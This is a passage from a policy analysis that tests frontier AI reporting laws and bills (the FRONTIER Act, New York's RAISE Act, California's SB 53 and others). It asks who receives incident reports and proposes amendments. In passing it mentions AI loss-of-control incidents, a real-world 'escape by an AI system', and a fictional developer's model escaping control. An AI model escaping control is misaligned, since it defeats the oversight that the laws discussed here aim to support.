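5. **Have someone independent review every claim.** The reviewer should be a judge with technical advisers, and the agency should have to prove its case. This lets more people see the secret, and a judge may underestimate the danger. The disputed passage can stay sealed until the ruling, but the court should announce immediately that the dispute exists and name the parties, as the British tribunal did in Apple's case.

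## Testing current laws and bills

To judge a complete law or bill, a reader can put five questions to its text:

1. What does the public get?
2. Who gets the rest?
3. Do all the recipients get it at the same time?
4. Who can block a report?
5. What happens if the first recipient does nothing?

The reader can then test the answers against the four scenarios: company leaders acting alone (A), the executive acting alone (B), the two acting together (C), and outsiders stealing from honest insiders (D). The fifth question usually takes the longest to answer, because drafters rarely plan for an official who ignores a report.

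### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) (H.R. 9925). LegiScan's tracking page for the bill, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists three sponsors from each party, led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. The House sent the bill to two committees on July 23. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service, so some of the July provisions described below may change. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress begins on January 3, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

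The bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, appointed by the commerce secretary. Most of the bill's duties fall on "large" developers, which have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and earned more than $50 million. "Very large" developers, which have spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion, have extra duties.

The public would get a lot of information. Large developers would publish their safety frameworks and a redacted yearly audit of whether they followed them. Every frontier developer would publish a report when it released a new model. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed outside assessor and publish a redacted version of the assessor's findings at least every six months.

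The under secretary would receive the rest in confidence. Developers would report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under California's SB 53, and large developers would normally send a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. They would also have to register, so the government would know which companies the law covers.

In scenario A, the FRONTIER Act is stronger than SB 53. It would probably have covered OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which California decided was below its threshold. The act counts a loss of control even if nobody is hurt, and its exclusion for tests applies only to deception. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, and fines could reach $1 million for each day of a violation.

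Under the bill, state attorneys general, who are outside the federal executive, could opt in to receive the incident reports and quarterly summaries under regulations that the under secretary "may" write. An under secretary who never wrote them could argue that no state had a way to opt in. Only attorneys general who have opted in may sue developers under the Act, so the same inaction could also stop the states from enforcing it. A state could ask a court to intervene, but that takes time.

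The gap is larger in Scenario B, because the bill does not require anyone to name government users. Giving an agency a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, so it requires no public report. A developer that supplies a model under secrecy obligations for security reasons can send its report to the under secretary and delay publication until it supplies the model to someone without those obligations. A model built for a single spy agency might therefore never have a public report. Like SB 53, the bill also excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

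In scenario C, the bill's best safeguard is its outside assessors, who could see unredacted records and refer violations straight to any state attorney general who had opted in. But their full reports would go to the developer and the under secretary, who are both suspects, and the under secretary could revoke an assessor's licence. The bill requires officials to check that assessors are independent of the AI industry, and the Government Accountability Office would report on this every year, but there is no matching requirement for independence from the government.

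The under secretary would also settle disputes about whether a developer had redacted too much from an assessment. In scenario C, the under secretary would be judging a fellow conspirator's redactions.

### Overriding state law

Like California, New York has a frontier AI law. Its governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which will issue yearly reports. Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill shortly before Obernolte and Trahan released an earlier federal draft in June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

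These laws are useful in scenario B because a president cannot dismiss the state officials who enforce them. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers about disclosing catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at existing state laws and names those of California, New York and Illinois, though a court might read "new" as exempting laws already in force. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases.

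The July bill sets no end date for its override of state laws, while the override in the June draft, called the Great American AI Act, would have lasted three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The June draft could have displaced the same three state laws, according to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper.

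The July bill also gives no start date for its override, so the override would normally apply as soon as the bill became law. But the under secretary would have 180 days to set up a system for receiving incident reports, and developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. If courts applied the override to existing laws, developers could go six months without having to report incidents to either the states or Commerce.

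The sponsors want to spare companies from following several sets of rules. Obernolte's office says the bill gives developers "a single, clear national standard to build on" and protects the public without slowing innovation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored what companies already did, and suggests those laws could serve as a blueprint for federal rules.

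Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, said the bill improved on the June draft but objected to the override. It also pointed out that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. In September, a coalition letter published by ARI (2026) urged senators to make federal law a minimum that states could exceed. LawAI, a legal research group, called the June draft the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it without narrowing the override and somewhat strengthening federal powers.

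The sponsors' argument supports a single set of duties, but it does not require that reports go to only one office. A developer that has written one report in one format can send it to five offices with little more work than sending it to one. The override therefore goes further than it needs to by replacing the states' right to demand reports with a right that depends on Commerce.

### The Senate draft and a narrower House bill

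Senators have discussed a different approach, but they had not published any text by mid-September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises Reuters' account of the terms, which comes from unnamed Senate aides and others close to the talks. Developers would have a duty of care requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

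Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. This power would help in scenario A. In B and C, the secretary could choose not to use it, and none of the reported terms would give the proof to anyone else.

Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the negotiators were at a standstill by the end of September. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said the committee could not vote on a bill until after the November election. The House had also moved slowly. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the floor by September 17.

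A narrower House bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, does better at informing Congress. Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it in June. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), developers would have seven days to tell the commerce secretary about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. The Commerce Department would then have 48 hours to pass the most serious incidents to congressional leaders and the chairs of the relevant committees. The department would also decide which models the law covers.

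### How the laws and bills compare

The last column of the table is a judgement about where each design would work reasonably well. "Partly B" means the president cannot easily silence the recipient, but the recipient may learn little about the government's own use of AI.

| Law or bill | What is public | Who gets the rest | All at once? | Who can block it | If the first recipient does nothing | Works in |
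|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Frameworks, model reports, redacted audits and assessments | Commerce, and states that opt in | No, except for the redacted audits and assessments | Commerce | States may get nothing. Congress relies on Commerce for a yearly total. | A, D |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | No publication reported | Commerce, then leaders in Congress | No | Commerce | Congress gets nothing. | A, D |
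| Senate draft, as reported | Not settled | The commerce secretary, on request | Not settled | The commerce secretary | No backup reported | A |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety plans, and the state's yearly reports | A state office | Only one recipient | The governor | The state attorney general can sue, but must first learn of a violation. | A, D, partly B |
| California's SB 53 | Frameworks and model reports | Cal OES | Only one recipient | The governor | Same as New York | A, D, partly B |
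| EU code of practice | Summaries, where needed to manage risk | The EU AI Office | Only one recipient | The European Commission | No automatic backup | A, D, partly B |

None of the six works well in scenario C. The voluntary federal framework under Executive Order 14409 does even worse, because the executive branch has not even published the framework's rules.

The federal proposals also depend heavily on one department. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could appoint and direct the official who receives the reports, licenses the assessors and writes the rules for the states. That official could also raise the spending and computing thresholds, which might exempt a friendly company. But raising them would require a public rule and 180 days' notice, so outsiders would have time to object.

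### Nine days or eleven months

Suppose Northfield AI, the fictional developer from the earlier notice, discovers on February 1, 2028, that it has lost control of a model. Under Moran's bill, it must tell Commerce by February 8, and if the incident is serious enough, Commerce must tell congressional leaders by February 10.

Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would learn of the incident sooner, by February 4. Congress would get only a yearly report that combines all the incidents and leaves out company names, so a legislator could learn of six incidents without knowing that five were at Northfield. The report would also omit anything that might harm national security or reveal a trade secret. The first report to include this incident might not arrive until January 2029.

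A July press release from Trahan's office included a statement that a recent escape by an AI system was the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Yet a developer could meet the bill's incident-reporting duty by telling one federal official in confidence. The public audits and assessments might reveal the incident later, but the developer could redact it.

Moran's bill would not solve scenario B by itself, because Commerce would decide which incidents were serious enough to pass on. But a missed deadline is easier to notice than a misleading total. If Northfield's chief executive mentioned the incident to a committee chair who had never heard of it, the chair would know to question Commerce. Under the FRONTIER Act, the chair would have no reason to expect a report for months.

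### Blocking a model and learning about it

The FRONTIER Act would give Congress and the courts much better information when the government blocks a model. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", or restrict it for particular people or purposes. Four congressional committees would get the order and the reasons for it within three days. The secretary would have to publish any final order, with redactions if necessary, and a federal court in Washington could overturn it.

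These provisions would help protect a company from an executive branch that uses safety as an excuse to punish it. The bill would also bar any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model on the same grounds, though officials could still cite different grounds.

Court review would be limited at first. The secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, and before a final order, courts could review only whether the law itself or the secretary's authority under it was constitutional. The June directive that led Anthropic to withdraw two models lasted 18 days. A provisional order of that length might expire without a judge considering whether the facts justified it.

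Even perfect court review of blocking decisions would do little in scenarios B and C, because an executive that is abusing a model wants it to keep running. If the Office of Public Order uses Northfield's model to find protest organisers, the secretary has no reason to suspend it, so there would be no order to send to Congress or for Northfield to challenge. The Senate draft has the same weakness, because the company could reportedly go to court only over a decision to block a release.

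A court reviewing a decision to block a model sees mainly the evidence behind that decision. It would not automatically receive the developer's other incident reports or learn which agencies were using the developer's models. Legislators who want a check on secret government use therefore have to create a separate right to that information.

### Amending the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is the best candidate to amend because it already has a reporting system and sponsors from both parties. Four changes would make it work much better in scenarios B and C.

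The most important change is to have developers send incident reports and quarterly summaries directly and simultaneously to five recipients: the under secretary, the House and Senate commerce committees, and two state attorneys general. Each committee's copy would go to its senior member from each party. The Republican attorneys general would choose one of the two state recipients from among themselves, and the Democratic attorneys general would choose the other. Any recipient could announce that a serious report existed without revealing its contents.

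Adding recipients makes a leak more likely. In the earlier model, going from one recipient to five raised the chance of a leak from 5% to 23%. If all 50 states received a copy, the chance of a leak from the states alone would be 92%, so the change names two attorneys general instead of leaving the opt-in open to all. Only the under secretary would receive working attack methods, so the other recipients might underestimate a technical danger.

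Developers would also have to publish a notice like Northfield's whenever they gave a federal agency access to an unreleased model, even for testing or under a secrecy agreement. If a judge agreed that a notice would expose a current operation, the developer would send it to the senior committee members instead. Foreign spies would learn which agencies were using new models, and some legitimate projects would have to wait for a judge or accept publicity.

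In scenario C the developer might file false reports or none, so the bill should also protect anyone who works for a developer or an outside assessor and takes evidence to one of the five recipients. Some of these people would be mistaken or have a grudge, and investigating their claims would take time and might expose trade secrets. Classified evidence would go only to the senior committee members.

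The final change would delay the override of state law until developers have begun filing federal reports. Companies would have to follow both state and federal rules for some months, but that modest burden is worth accepting to avoid a period when neither applies.

The rest of the override could stay, because the five recipients would get their reports under a federal statute that the executive could not change alone, and companies would keep the single standard that the sponsors want. Many critics would still prefer to remove it, with good reason, since state laws protect against a future Congress that repeals the federal one. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the industry had already objected to the June draft's audits and data-sharing requirements. It would still have complaints, since these amendments would require more sharing.

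With these changes, the public in scenario B would know that the Office of Public Order had access to Northfield's model, and legislators could question the office while it still had access. In scenario C, an engineer who saw that Northfield had left the office out of its notice could take the evidence to an attorney general from the party that opposes the president.

The amended bill would still not reveal what the office did with the model, because it applies to developers, not agencies. Finding that out would require a separate law on agencies' own AI logs, like the one Forethought proposes, but those logs carry a greater security risk.
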